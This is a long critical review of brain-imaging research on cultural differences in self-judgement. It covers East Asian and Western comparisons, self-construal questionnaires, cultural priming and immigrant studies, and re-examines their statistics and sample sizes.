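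Westerners use the TPJ to judge themselves too, so any cultural difference in the TPJ is likely to be one of degree. Van der Cruijsen, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Direct and reflected self-concept show increasing similarity across adolescence*, had 150 adolescents aged 11 to 21 in the Netherlands judge their traits from their own perspective and from that of their peers. Both kinds of judgement engaged the mPFC and the right TPJ. Older participants' own ratings were closer to those they expected from peers, and their mPFC activity differed less between the two perspectives.

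### Religious differences within China

People in China also think about the self in different ways, partly because of their religious beliefs. In 2008 Han and colleagues compared Chinese Christians with non-religious Chinese participants, reasoning that Christianity encourages believers to judge themselves from God's perspective. Both groups judged whether traits described themselves or a public figure. Self-judgement increased activity in the ventral mPFC in the non-religious group and in the dorsal mPFC in the Christians. Participants also rated how important Jesus's judgement was in evaluating a person's character, and those who gave higher ratings had more activity in the dorsal mPFC.

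This fits with research described by Pfeifer and colleagues that associates the dorsal mPFC with distinguishing one's own view of oneself from other people's. The Christians may have been considering another point of view, though not that of a relative or classmate. A general difference in interdependence is a less obvious explanation. *Is the Self Always Better than a Friend?*, a later paper, mentions pilot data in which Chinese Christians and atheists both scored higher on interdependence than on independence. Those data are unpublished, though, and one group could still have been more interdependent than the other.

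People also choose their religion, or grow up in families that did, so Christian belief may not have caused the difference. But the comparison shows that two groups in one country can engage different parts of the mPFC, so a sample of Chinese students can't represent Chinese people in general.

One might expect Tibetan Buddhism to make a larger difference, since it teaches that the self is an illusion. For *Religious beliefs influence neural substrates of self-reflection in Tibetans* (2010), Wu, Wang and colleagues scanned students at Minzu University in Beijing as they judged themselves, their mother and a famous writer. They analysed data from 16 Han Chinese and 15 Tibetans. A small region of the mPFC was more active when the Han students judged themselves than when they judged the writer (t(15) = 8.19), but the difference was not significant in the Tibetans (t(14) = 2.00). The two groups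 differed significantly (p ≈ 0.04). Wu and colleagues wrote that it "almost seems as if there were no 'self'" among the Tibetans.

The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The Tibetans' responses to self and writer differed by about half a standard deviation (p ≈ 0.065), and the true difference could be more than one standard deviation. Wu and colleagues also centred their region on the peak response of both groups combined. The Han students' much stronger response probably had the most influence on where that peak fell, and a sphere with a three-millimetre radius could easily miss a Tibetan response slightly further away.

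The memory results are even harder to reconcile with an absent self. After the scan, the students had to tell the adjectives they had judged from new ones. Wu and colleagues measured how well they did this with d′, which is zero for guessing. The Han students scored 1.41 for words about themselves and 1.15 for words about the writer, and the Tibetans scored 0.88 and 0.70. Both groups therefore scored about a quarter higher on words about themselves. Wu and colleagues say in their abstract that the Tibetans' behaviour showed no typical self-reference pattern, but in their follow-up statistical tests the Tibetans' memory differed significantly between the tasks.

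Wu and colleagues also don't report how devout the students were. They inferred the Tibetans' beliefs from their ethnicity, so the experiment compares two ethnic groups and can't isolate the effect of Buddhism. Oddly, neither group showed more mPFC activity for their mother than for the writer, although that difference was one of the main results for Chinese students in the 2007 comparison.

### Combining the studies

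These experiments are small, so pooling them should help. In 2014 Han and Ma published a meta-analysis of 35 fMRI studies, looking for brain regions where activity differed consistently between East Asians and Westerners. They sorted the tasks into social thinking (which includes judging oneself and working out what others think), social emotion, and tasks with no social content.

| Type of task | Stronger in East Asians | Stronger in Westerners |
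|---|---|---|
| Social thinking | Dorsal mPFC, side of the frontal lobe, TPJ | Ventral mPFC, anterior cingulate, insula on both sides |
| Social emotion | Upper side of the right frontal lobe | Left insula, tip of the right temporal lobe |
| Non-social | Left parietal and occipital areas | Right lingual gyrus, right inferior parietal cortex, precuneus |

(The insula is a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain and often responds to emotion and bodily sensations. The lingual gyrus and precuneus lie towards the back of the brain.)

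The results for social thinking agree with Ma and colleagues' findings on the TPJ, but the mPFC results differ by region. Westerners had stronger activity in the lower part and East Asians in the upper part, so Westerners' greater use of the mPFC is limited to its lower part. Chinese Christians might be expected to have a somewhat more Western outlook, but they differed from non-religious Chinese participants in the direction that Han and Ma associate with East Asia. A difference in how much people consider other points of view can explain this result, which doesn't fit easily on a scale from Western to Eastern.

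The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about self-judgement than the number 35 suggests. Self-judgement was only one of the tasks in the social category, and a region such as the TPJ could be in the table because of experiments in which people thought about somebody else. The meta-analysis also leaves out null results, as do other analyses that pool peak locations.

Software errors may also have affected Han and Ma's results. Many meta-analyses of this kind used a program called GingerALE, whose developers described flaws in its statistical corrections in *Implementation errors in the GingerALE Software* (2017). The flaws made the thresholds more lenient than users intended, and the developers fixed them in 2015 and 2016, after Han and Ma's analysis came out. Keuken and colleagues reran a 2014 meta-analysis of perceptual decisions with the repaired program, and their *Corrigendum* listed all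 twelve locations from the comparison of task with control as no longer significant, although some results from another comparison survived. If Han and Ma used an affected version, someone should rerun their analysis before relying on the weaker entries in the table.

### Other explanations for the differences

National groups differ in many ways besides how their members think about themselves, including language. Wu and colleagues translated their adjectives from Mandarin into Tibetan, which made the words longer. The Tibetans took 1,311 milliseconds on average to judge themselves, against 877 for the Han students. They were also slower when they judged only the font (845 against 622), so much of the delay had nothing to do with the self. Wu and colleagues argue that this shouldn't affect the brain results because the processing was very similar in both groups. Subtracting the writer condition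 removes a delay that affects all judgements equally, but it can't remove differences in what the translated words mean or how naturally they describe a person.

An apparent cultural difference may come from the use of different scanners. Pfeifer and colleagues urge extreme caution about their national comparison because they scanned every Chinese participant at one site and every American at another. They also no longer had the raw American data and had to convert locations between two systems of brain coordinates. The Americans were about five years older on average. Subtracting one condition from another does not remove differences between scanners. If one machine registers every response as 1.5 times as large, a contrast of 0.4 becomes 0.6.

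A more sensitive scanner can't easily explain the results of Ma and colleagues, however. The Danes had the larger response in the mPFC and the Chinese had the larger one in the TPJ, whereas a more sensitive scanner should have raised both responses in the same group. A scanner could still lose signal in only one region, and the ventral mPFC is especially vulnerable because it is close to air-filled sinuses that distort the magnetic field.

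Scanning both groups on one machine is a better way to rule out differences between scanners. *Cultural influences on social feedback processing of character traits* did this with German and Chinese participants in Berlin. They rated their own and another person's traits, received feedback from people they had just met, and rated the traits again. The researchers tested an mPFC region taken from Ma and colleagues' results and again found a larger self-related response in the Western group, so scanner differences probably don't explain the mPFC finding. However, the task was different, and Chinese people who move to Berlin may not be typical of those who stay in China.

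The choice of public figure could also produce an apparent cultural difference. Researchers usually want a figure each group knows, so they often use a different person for each. Wu and colleagues used Lu Xun for the Han students and the poet Don-grub-rgyal for the Tibetans. Suppose that both groups' mPFC response to themselves is 0.6, but their response to the public figure is 0.2 in one group and 0.35 in the other, because the second group knows or admires its figure more. The self-minus-figure contrasts are then 0.4 and 0.25, so the groups appear to differ in self-judgement when they differ only in their response to the figure. Researchers can check for this by comparing each condition separately with a neutral task and by having participants rate the figure's familiarity.

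The difference in brain activity might also reflect task strategy, since Ma and colleagues themselves propose that cultures teach different strategies. Two people might hold the same settled belief that they are shy, but one might answer by remembering parties and the other by recalling what friends have said. Their brain activity would then differ even though their beliefs about themselves were the same on this point. To separate strategy from self-concept, researchers could tell both groups which strategy to use and see whether the difference between them shrinks. They could also repeat the questions a month later, since how people reach an answer does not reliably predict whether they will give it again.

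## Whether self-construal explains the neural differences

Researchers usually explain cultural differences in the mPFC by self-construal. On this account, interdependent people represent close others as part of themselves, so judging one's mother engages the mPFC much as judging oneself does. Comparing nationalities is a weak test of this, because nationalities differ in so many other ways. If the account is right, though, more interdependent people within a single country should also show a smaller gap between their mPFC responses to themselves and to their mothers. To check that, researchers have to measure self-construal in the same people they scan.

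### General and contextual self-descriptions

Chiao and colleagues scanned 12 Japanese students in Japan and 12 white American students in Chicago. The students read sentences in their own language for four seconds each. For some sentences, they decided whether the sentence described them in general; for others, whether it described them when they were talking to their mother; and for the rest, whether it was in italics. Afterwards they filled in Singelis's questionnaire, and the researchers used their answers to sort them into individualists and collectivists.

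As the researchers predicted, individualists' mPFC responded more to general than to contextual descriptions (t(9) = 2.44), while collectivists' mPFC responded more to contextual ones (t(13) = 2.96). Both differences are a little under 0.8 standard deviations.

| | Individualists | Collectivists |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 | 5 |
| White American | 3 | 9 |
| Stronger mPFC response to | General descriptions | Contextual descriptions |
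| General descriptions they agreed with | 77% | 77% |
| Contextual descriptions they agreed with | 62% | 65% |

When the researchers grouped the same students by nationality, they found no significant interaction with the type of judgement (F(2,44) = 0.99, p = 0.38). They concluded that the values people endorse, and not necessarily their nationality, affect how the mPFC responds. The evidence for an effect of values is stronger than the evidence against an effect of nationality, because with 12 people per country, a test like this would miss even a large difference about half the time. They also did not test whether self-construal predicts the response better than nationality does.

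Different scanners probably don't explain the crossover, because a more sensitive machine would enlarge a difference between general and contextual judgements without reversing it. But the same interaction also appeared, and was stronger, in parts of the right temporal lobe, the left occipital lobe and the area around the left hippocampus (peak Z between 3.41 and 3.59, against 2.92 in the mPFC). The mPFC result counts because Chiao and colleagues had picked that region beforehand.

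The students' answers are harder to interpret. Individualists and collectivists agreed with the same share of general descriptions and nearly the same share of contextual ones, and there was no interaction in response times either. Chiao and colleagues see this as an advantage of scanning, which detected an influence that behaviour did not reveal. It could also mean that the two groups had similar self-concepts but reached their answers in different ways. But the share of sentences people accept is a crude measure, since two people can each accept 77 per cent without accepting the same ones.

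More importantly, participants in this experiment judged what they themselves are like with their mother and never judged her, so the result doesn't directly show whether interdependent people represent her as part of the self. It fits better with Moran and colleagues' proposal that the mPFC responds to whatever matters to someone's self-concept. How I behave with my mother presumably matters more to my self-concept if I think of myself largely through my relationships.

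In Chiao and colleagues' data, neither self-construal nor the type of description changed the mPFC response on its own; only the combination did. So the result also doesn't support the common summary that independence is associated with more mPFC activity during self-judgement, which still appears in a 2026 review, *Understanding stress from a cultural perspective*.

### How large the correlation is

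Chiao and colleagues also treated self-construal as a matter of degree. They reversed their index so that higher scores meant more collectivist, then correlated it with the contextual-minus-general contrast across all 24 students. The correlation in the mPFC was 0.70. This restates the group result, since it uses the same people, scans and questionnaires. Taken at face value, the correlation would mean that self-construal accounts for about half of the variation in the brain response (0.70² = 0.49).

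A sample of 24 leaves a lot of room around that figure. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln[(1 + 0.70) / (1 − 0.70)] ≈ 0.867

standard error = 1 / √(24 − 3) ≈ 0.218

95 per cent interval for z: 0.867 ± 1.96 × 0.218, or 0.440 to 1.295

Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.86, so self-construal might account for anywhere from 17 to 74 per cent of the variation.

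Even this interval is too optimistic, because it assumes the researchers chose the location before looking at the correlations, when they actually searched the whole brain for voxels whose response correlated with the index. The peak they report in the mPFC has a Z of 3.75, about what a correlation of 0.70 produces in 24 people, so the 0.70 seems to come from the place where the correlation was strongest. Their threshold also required a correlation of just over 0.5, so if the true correlation were 0.3, the estimate at any voxel that passed would be more than two-thirds too high.

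A measured correlation is the true correlation plus chance error, and in the voxel with the highest correlation, that error is likely to be positive. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.5 throughout a region large enough to contain the equivalent of five independent measurements. The highest of the five will be, on average, about 1.16 standard errors too high. On the z scale, that raises 0.549 to 0.803, so the researchers would report a correlation of about 0.67. They would have done nothing dishonest, and the relationship would be real, but it would appear to explain 45 per cent of the variation instead of 25.

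Chiao and colleagues corrected their significance test for the search within the mPFC. That supports the claim that there is some correlation, but it doesn't correct the estimate of its size. To estimate the size fairly, they could have averaged the response over the sphere they had already taken from other researchers' studies, or found the location in half of the participants and measured the correlation in the other half.

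The questionnaire gives another reason for doubt. Noise in two measurements limits how strongly they can correlate, even if the things they measure are perfectly related. The limit is

√(reliability of questionnaire index × reliability of brain contrast)

where reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that isn't measurement noise. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Nodal Centrality and Connectivity Profiles Underlying Independent and Interdependent Self-Construal*, gave a Chinese version of the same 24-item scale to 67 students. They report reliabilities of 0.73 for the independence half and 0.77 for the interdependence half, and a correlation of 0.24 between the halves. Subtracting one half from the other removes some of what they share and keeps the noise of both, so the difference is less reliable than either half:

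(0.75 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.67

If the brain contrast had a reliability of 0.5, the highest expected correlation would be √(0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58. A long-run correlation of 0.70 would require a reliability of at least 0.73, even if the underlying relationship were perfect. Nobody thinks it is perfect, so the long-run correlation is very probably well below 0.70.

Studies with larger samples tend to find smaller correlations. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) studied 265 Chinese students in *The neural basis of independence versus interdependence orientations*. They used two questionnaires to score how independent each student was relative to how interdependent, and estimated the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. More independent students had more grey matter in part of the ventral mPFC. The peak had a Z of 3.82, which in a sample that size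 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.23, even though it is again the strongest point found in a search. The study measured volume rather than activity, so this figure can't replace Chiao and colleagues' estimate. But if the relationship between self-construal and mPFC activity were equally weak, an experiment would need about 145 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

Wang and colleagues estimate that they had about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20. That is correct for the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, but at the stricter threshold of 0.005 that they name, the chance is nearer 70 per cent. Their sample is still one of the few in this literature large enough to address the question.

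### Interdependence and the gap between self and mother

In 2010 Ray and colleagues came closer to testing the overlap account. They had Americans of various ethnicities judge whether adjectives described themselves or their mothers. As controls, the participants also judged whether the words were positive and what font they were in. They then had their interdependence scored with Singelis's questionnaire. If interdependent people represent their mothers as part of themselves, those with higher interdependence scores should have shown a smaller self-minus-mother difference in the mPFC. Instead they showed a larger one, both there and in the posterior cingulate.

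This finding is a problem for the overlap account, and the study's design makes it hard to dismiss. All the participants lived in the same country, and the self-minus-mother contrast doesn't depend on how well they know a public figure, so several possible explanations for a difference between Beijing and Copenhagen don't apply here.

One possible explanation is that interdependent people think more about their relationships when they judge themselves. Someone asked whether she is patient may think of how she is with her sister, her colleagues and her children. Pfeifer and colleagues suggested that the mPFC may be especially engaged when people consider themselves in relation to others. Suppose that high interdependence adds 0.1 to the mPFC's response to the mother and 0.2 to its response to the self. The mother then engages the mPFC more than she would in an independent person, which is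 consistent with the overlap account, but the gap between self and mother still widens by 0.1.

This would reconcile Ray and colleagues' result with the account, but if a small gap between self and mother is a sign of interdependence in Beijing and a large one is a sign of it in America, researchers can no longer use the gap as a test. They would have to predict separately how interdependence should change the response to self and the response to mother, and then measure each against a neutral task such as judging the font.

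A defender could also say that interdependence among Americans isn't the same as interdependence in China. An American who agrees with many of the interdependent statements might be deferential at work without being unusually close to her mother. That is a reasonable reply, so the same test is needed within a Chinese sample. *Does self-construal predict activity in the social brain network?* describes one such test. The researchers scanned Chinese adults while they reflected on their own and their mother's attributes. Each participant had either two short or two long copies of a stretch of DNA that affects how the brain recycles serotonin. The two groups had similar self-construal scores, but the relationship between those scores and brain activity depended on the variant.

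If that is right, the effect of self-construal on the brain varies even among people of one nationality, and pooling everybody could hide an effect that exists in some of them. But the result calls for a good deal of caution, because other claims about this stretch of DNA have often failed to replicate. Splitting a sample by genotype also leaves fewer people in each half and creates more opportunities for a pattern to appear by chance.

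Studies that don't use a judgement task haven't settled which kind of self-construal goes with a more prominent mPFC. Wang and colleagues linked independence to a larger ventral mPFC. Xiao and colleagues scanned their 67 students at rest and measured how strongly each voxel's activity correlated with that of voxels elsewhere in the brain. More interdependent students had a better-connected ventral mPFC, while more independent students had better-connected visual areas at the back of the brain. These findings are compatible, since a region can be smaller and better connected, but it would be hard to derive both from the idea that interdependent people include their mothers in the self.

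Xiao and colleagues' numbers should be discounted in the same way as the 0.70. They report a correlation of 0.60 between interdependence and the connectedness of the ventral mPFC, after adjusting for independence, age, sex and head movement. But they chose that region because its connectedness correlated with interdependence in the same 67 people.

### What the questionnaires measure

There are good reasons not to take the questionnaire scores at face value, as the argument has done so far. In Chiao and colleagues' sample, for example, most of the Japanese counted as individualists and most of the Americans as collectivists. With 24 people, an imbalance like that would arise by chance about one time in five. But Chiao and colleagues point out that it agrees with a 2002 meta-analysis by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, which found native Japanese less collectivist than white Americans. Chinese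 samples in the meta-analysis fitted the expected pattern much better, so comparisons that used Chinese participants are less of a concern, but the Japanese results mean that "East Asian" is not a safe stand-in for "interdependent".

The Japanese may really be less interdependent than the theory says, or they may use the questionnaire differently. A Japanese student asked whether speaking up in class is a problem for her probably compares herself with her classmates. If they hardly ever speak, she may rate herself as bold, although she speaks less than an American who rates himself as shy. Psychologists call this the reference-group problem. A scale with this problem can rank people within a country quite well but still rank the countries themselves in the wrong order.

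Chiao and colleagues cite this kind of problem as a reason to prefer brain measures to behavioural ones. But it also affects their own analysis, because they used the same questionnaire to decide who was an individualist and put Japanese and American scores on one scale. A Japanese student and an American with the same index of +0.5 might have quite different views of themselves.

Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy*, questioned whether independence and interdependence are the right categories. They developed a new model from a survey of 2,924 students in 16 nations and tested it on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. They found seven dimensions instead of one, each with a more independent and a more interdependent end. These include difference from others, connection to others, self-direction, self-reliance, consistency and self-expression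 (listed in an open textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges). The results supported some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions, but cultures did not line up from West to East. Most groups were independent in some ways and interdependent in others, and the mixture varied with a nation's wealth and religious heritage as well as its individualism.

The brain studies have been testing different things under the name "self-construal". Chiao and colleagues' contrast between general and contextual descriptions is closest to consistency, meaning how much people see themselves as the same from one situation to the next. The overlap between self and mother is closer to connection. Someone might feel inseparable from her family and also think that she is the same person wherever she goes. Singelis's scale would combine these into a middling score, which would be a poor predictor of either kind of brain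 response.

Other research divides interdependence further. Coşkan, Phalet and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Context Matters*, had Belgian and Turkish students describe themselves in relation to either their mother or a teacher. Averaged over both relationships, the Belgians were more autonomous and less related to others, as expected. But the researchers argue that the type of relationship matters as well as the culture. If so, a general interdependence score may not reveal much about how someone thinks of her mother. Mamat, Huang and colleagues, in *Relational Self Versus Collective Self*, compared two ethnic groups within China. Han participants rated their group memberships as less important than their relationships or their private selves, but Uyghur participants did not.

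The Han ranking fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that Chinese students' mPFC responded more to their mothers than to Chinese people in general. Interdependence with particular people and loyalty to a group may be largely separate. Xiao and colleagues found something similar when students divided points between anonymous members of their own team and another team. Students who were more interdependent relative to their independence favoured their own team slightly less (a correlation of −0.26), although collectivists are usually expected to put the group first.

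Researchers have since extended this work to regions that the East–West comparison left out. *Neither Eastern nor Western* (2023) examines eight Mediterranean societies in which honour is a central value. Honour requires people to assert their worth and compete with others, which seems independent, but also to protect how others see them, which seems interdependent.

### The case for measuring culture in the brain

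Defenders of cultural neuroscience accept that questionnaires have these problems, but *Culture Embrained* (2017) argues that neural indicators of culture are reliably linked to individual differences such as self-construal and acculturation, while traditional self-reports and performance measures are not. The mediation result from the Danish and Chinese comparison, in which interdependence statistically accounted for the difference in the TPJ, is an example of this kind of link.

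This argument has some merit. Noise in a questionnaire normally weakens its correlation with anything else, so a brain measure that repeatedly predicted questionnaire scores despite the noise would deserve serious attention. The usual performance measure, memory for words judged in relation to oneself or to others, does seem to do badly. Englert reported in *Depth-of-processing effects for self- and other-reference* (2024) that it had "little success" in capturing self-construal, in tests of both recall and recognition.

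But Englert's result may not help the defenders. The 2007 scans followed up a memory difference that researchers had explained by interdependence. If memory for self and mother doesn't vary with interdependence between people, that explanation of the memory difference becomes doubtful, and the brain result loses some of the support the explanation gave it.

The imaging results also don't fit well with the claim of a reliable link. A reliable link would produce the same change in the same region across studies of the same kind of self-construal. Instead, the mPFC response has been associated with self-construal in opposite directions depending on the type of description, and the one direct test in Americans contradicted the prediction about mothers. Both findings have possible explanations, but researchers proposed those explanations after seeing the data. The TPJ result is more promising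 because it follows from the theory, although it doesn't concern the overlap between self and mother.

A better test would measure connection and consistency separately in a couple of hundred people from one country, and have each person judge themselves, their mother and a font. If the overlap account is right, people who score high on connection will show a stronger mPFC response to their mother, whatever they score on consistency. If they don't, self-construal will not explain any difference in that response between Chinese and Western participants. Even a positive result would be only a correlation. Chiao's group tried to change self-construal itself by priming bicultural people with one outlook or the other before they judged themselves.

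## Changes within one person after cultural priming or migration

Scanning the same person in two situations is better than comparing groups for learning whether self-judgement depends on context. Danish and Chinese adults differ in language, schooling and much else, and even two students from the same city may have thought differently about themselves since childhood. A person who is scanned twice has the same upbringing both times. Cultural priming studies use images or words from one culture to bring its outlook to mind, then test for changes within minutes. Migration studies look for changes over months or years in a new country.

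Priming experiments usually recruit bicultural people, who know two cultures well. In 2000 Hong and colleagues showed Chinese Americans either Chinese pictures, such as chopsticks, calligraphy and an opera singer, or American ones, such as Mickey Mouse, a cowboy and the Statue of Liberty. People then thought and behaved in ways more typical of the culture they had just seen. In theory, bicultural people hold both outlooks in memory and use whichever one the situation brings to mind.

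### Hong Kong students scanned on two days

Ng and colleagues combined this method with brain scanning in 2010. They recruited 18 bicultural students in Hong Kong and analysed data from 15. Each student had one scan after looking at Western images and another, on a different day, after looking at Chinese images. The students judged themselves, their mother and a person they were not close to. After the Western images, the ventral mPFC responded more strongly to the self than to the mother (Z = 4.56). After the Chinese images, Ng and colleagues found no activation specific to the self.

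It is tempting to conclude that the students had a Western brain pattern on one day and the Chinese pattern from the 2007 comparison on the other. *Influence of acculturation on the ERP correlates of self- and other-referencing* cites the experiment in this spirit, as evidence that thinking about one's mother activates the same region as thinking about oneself, particularly after Chinese primes. But the gap between self and mother can close in two ways. The response to the mother might rise to match the response to the self, or the response to the self might fall. With invented numbers:

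| | Self | Mother | Distant person | Self − mother | Self − distant person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After Western images | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| After Chinese images, if the mother's response rises | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After Chinese images, if the self response falls | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Only the first of these resembles a merging of self and mother, and a weaker self signal explains the last column better. If self and mother had merged, both should still have differed from someone the students weren't close to, but Ng and colleagues detected no difference between the self and the distant person after the Chinese images.

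The signal may have been weaker because the students thought less about themselves that day, or because they judged themselves by recalling what other people expect of them, which may depend less on the ventral mPFC. The Chinese images may also have had no effect, while the Western images strengthened the response to the self. A third scan after other pictures, such as landscapes or furniture, would help show which set of images changed the response.

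The two days probably differed less than these results suggest. A Z of 4.56 in 15 people corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. Z values in such reports usually describe the strongest voxel in a search, so this one probably overstates the difference. For the other day, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.55 standard deviations either side of the observed value, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for the self. As with two groups, finding a clear gap on one day and no detectable gap on the other does not establish that the gap changed.

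### A ten-minute exercise in Chicago

In *Dynamic Cultural Influences on Neural Representations of the Self*, Chiao, Harada and colleagues also used words as primes, randomly assigning 30 Asian American students in Chicago to an individualist or a collectivist group of 15. Both groups read a story about a general who must choose a warrior to send to his king. In the individualist version he picks the best-qualified man, and in the collectivist version he picks a relative. The individualist group then thought for two minutes about what made them different from their family and friends, and spent eight minutes writing about what they expected of themselves. The collectivist group thought about what they had in common with family and friends, and wrote about what those people expected of them.

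In the scanner, the students did the task that Chiao's group had used with Japanese and white American students. They judged whether sentences described them, either in general or when talking to their mother. The mPFC and the posterior cingulate responded more to general descriptions after the individualist exercise and more to contextual ones after the collectivist exercise.

The mPFC pattern matches the one the group had found when they sorted people by questionnaire, but this evidence is stronger. In the questionnaire study, anything that goes along with a person's self-construal score might explain its correlation with brain activity. Here the students did not choose their exercise, so such differences between people are less likely to explain the result. As Chiao and colleagues point out, the result also counts against inborn neural differences between East Asians and Westerners, since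 a short writing task seems to have been enough to reverse the pattern.

No student did both exercises, so the experiment did not observe change within anyone. The change is inferred from differences between two groups that random assignment should have made alike. But with 15 people in each, two random groups will typically differ by about 0.3 standard deviations on any characteristic by chance.

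The brain effects were also patchy. The predicted pattern covered 15 voxels in the mPFC and 8 in the posterior cingulate, and about 60 in the whole brain. The opposite pattern, with less activity for descriptions that matched the prime, covered about 670. Chiao and colleagues had predicted some of this, because areas at the side of the frontal lobe and towards the back of the brain often respond less when people meet an idea related to one they have just thought about. They had not predicted lower activity in the cingulate cortex, where it appeared in three places, one near the mPFC. By their own coordinates, the posterior cingulate peak also lies outside the eight-millimetre sphere they used to correct for multiple tests there, about 12 millimetres from its centre. The mPFC peak is well inside its sphere, so the mPFC result is more secure.

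Chiao and colleagues report larger effects in students who responded more strongly to the prime. Four raters scored each essay for how much its writer valued being unique and being similar to others. The difference between these scores correlated with the general-minus-contextual contrast at 0.46 in the mPFC and 0.31 in the posterior cingulate. The paper gives p < 0.05 for the second correlation, but in 30 people a correlation of 0.31 has a two-tailed p of about 0.10. The two groups' essays also differed by nearly five points on this index, so both correlations largely reflect the difference between the groups. The essay scores may only show that students told to write about their differences did so.

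What the students said about themselves hardly differed.

| | Individualist exercise | Collectivist exercise |
|---|---|---|
| General descriptions they agreed with | 83% | 85% |
| Contextual descriptions they agreed with | 71% | 73% |
| Stronger mPFC response to | General descriptions | Contextual descriptions |

The primes didn't change how the students described themselves, whereas earlier behavioural experiments with the same primes, in the United States and Hong Kong, had found that people describe themselves in more general terms after an individualist prime and in more contextual terms after a collectivist one. Chiao and colleagues suggest that their sample was too small to show this effect, or that people familiar with collectivist norms are reluctant to reveal themselves in a laboratory. As in their earlier experiment, they take the brain result as a sign that scanning is more sensitive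 than asking people about themselves. But the best evidence of a change in self-concept would be a change in people's answers. The exercise may instead have changed which descriptions caught the students' attention.

### How well priming replicates

Priming research has a poor replication record. Several famous effects in social psychology disappeared when larger teams tried to reproduce them, so a priming result needs more support than most. With 15 people per group, the Chicago experiment had only slightly more statistical power than the 2007 comparison.

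The other brain studies offer some support, but they don't replicate one another. Harada and colleagues, also in 2010, primed Asian Americans with both outlooks and had them judge themselves, their father and an unfamiliar person. The primes affected the dorsal mPFC, whereas Ng and colleagues found an effect in the ventral part. In 2007 Sui and Han had Chinese participants look at their own face and a familiar one. Part of the right frontal lobe responded more to their own face, and the difference was larger after an individualist prime.

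*Accessible cultural mind-set modulates default mode activity* (2013) examined the default mode network, a set of regions including the mPFC and posterior cingulate that are most active when people have no particular task. Self-construal priming was associated with changes in this network both during tasks and at rest, although the researchers detected no difference between primes in how closely distant regions worked together. If a prime changes activity even at rest, it may affect more than self-judgement, for example how much people daydream.

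There are several positive results, in different places and with different primes and tasks. One would expect roughly this pattern if priming had a real effect that depended on the details, but also if small studies sometimes found differences by chance and researchers published those.

Priming had no detectable effect on brain activity or later memory in the imaging study of bicultural Asian Americans whose dorsal mPFC responded more to the mother than to the self. The 31 participants with usable data had been born in East Asia and had lived in the United States for about seven years on average. Before the judgement task, each rated Asian faces, white faces or blends of the two. In the subset whose memory the researchers analysed, people remembered words about themselves better than words about their mothers, with no sign that Asian faces gave the mother an advantage. But with only about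 ten people per prime, the study would probably have missed even a large effect. The researchers also suspected that faces are a weaker prime than cultural icons or an essay about one's family.

It seems reasonable to believe that primes can change how bicultural people approach a self-judgement task, but to have little confidence in any particular claim about which brain region changes or by how much. A good replication would test each person after both primes, as Ng and colleagues did, and also after a neutral one. If the self–mother gap changed by 0.3 standard deviations, a study would need about 90 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

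### Chinese immigrants in the scanner

Migration changes far more of a person's environment than a brief priming task does. Chen, Wagner and colleagues (2013), in *Medial prefrontal cortex differentiates self from mother in Chinese*, found that Chinese people newly arrived in the United States had more mPFC activity when judging themselves than when judging their mothers, as the Western students did in the 2007 study.

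These people had only just arrived in America, so living there probably doesn't explain the result. Chen and colleagues describe them in the title as "self-motivated immigrants", and people who decide to leave their family and build a life abroad may already have been more independent than those who stay. It is also possible that Chinese people in general show some difference between self and mother, and that 13 students in Beijing were too few to reveal it. Because the immigrants were scanned only once, after they arrived, the study can't show that anything changed.

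In a longitudinal follow-up, *Activity in cortical midline structures is modulated by self-construal changes during acculturation* (2015), Chen's group studied 27 recent immigrants whose native language was Chinese. *Brain-As-Predictor Approach* (Chen, Heatherton and Freeman, 2015) summarises the study as finding that immigrants who acculturated more showed more activation for themselves than for close others in the ventral mPFC. *Use of self-referencing memory strategies change over time with acculturation* (Gilliam and Gutchess, 2024) reports that brain activity in the study diverged over time between immigrants whose self-construal became less like that of "Easterners" and those whose self-construal became more like it.

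That divergence is useful evidence because practice with the task, fading homesickness or a change to the scanner could explain a shift in everybody's brain response between scans, but none of these would obviously affect people differently according to how their self-construal was changing. But 27 people is a small sample for studying individual differences, since only correlations above about 0.38 would be significant.

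It is also unclear whether the brain difference or acculturation came first. Chen, Heatherton and Freeman are interested in whether brain activity can predict how people will acculturate. In a second study they describe, Chinese graduate students whose reward system responded more to smiling faces from their own group had more friends from that group on a social networking site. Similarly, immigrants who already distinguish sharply between themselves and their mothers might take more readily to American life, in which case the brain difference would be partly a cause of acculturation. To find out, researchers would need to scan people before they leave home, and scan others who stay.

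### Memory after sixteen months

Gilliam and Gutchess used a memory test rather than brain scans to follow Chinese students at Brandeis University, near Boston. The students judged whether words described themselves, a person close to them whom they had chosen, or a farm animal, and after a ten-minute break tried to recognise the words. They took the test twice, 16 months apart on average. Of the 92 who took part the first time, 40 came back and 35 provided usable data.

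The researchers also asked the students how much they wanted to take part in American life (its friendships, traditions and habits) and in Chinese life, and subtracted the second score from the first to measure their preference for American life. Students whose preference increased tended to show a growing memory advantage for the self over the close other (β = 0.41, p = 0.01). Here β is the number of standard deviations by which one measure changes when the other rises by one standard deviation. A student whose preference rose by 1.45 points would remember about one more self word, relative to close-other words, out of 18 or 19.

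On average, the self advantage was about the same at both sessions (p = 0.87 for the interaction between time and type of word). Students who came to like America more were presumably balanced by others who came to like it less.

Self-construal predicted the self advantage poorly, and less well than wanting to belong to the new culture did. People who became more independent, relative to interdependent, showed only a slight, non-significant increase in the self advantage (β = 0.12), but a smaller advantage for close-other words over farm-animal words (β = −0.36, p = 0.03). These results fit badly with the usual account, in which people remember more about themselves because they come to see themselves as independent.

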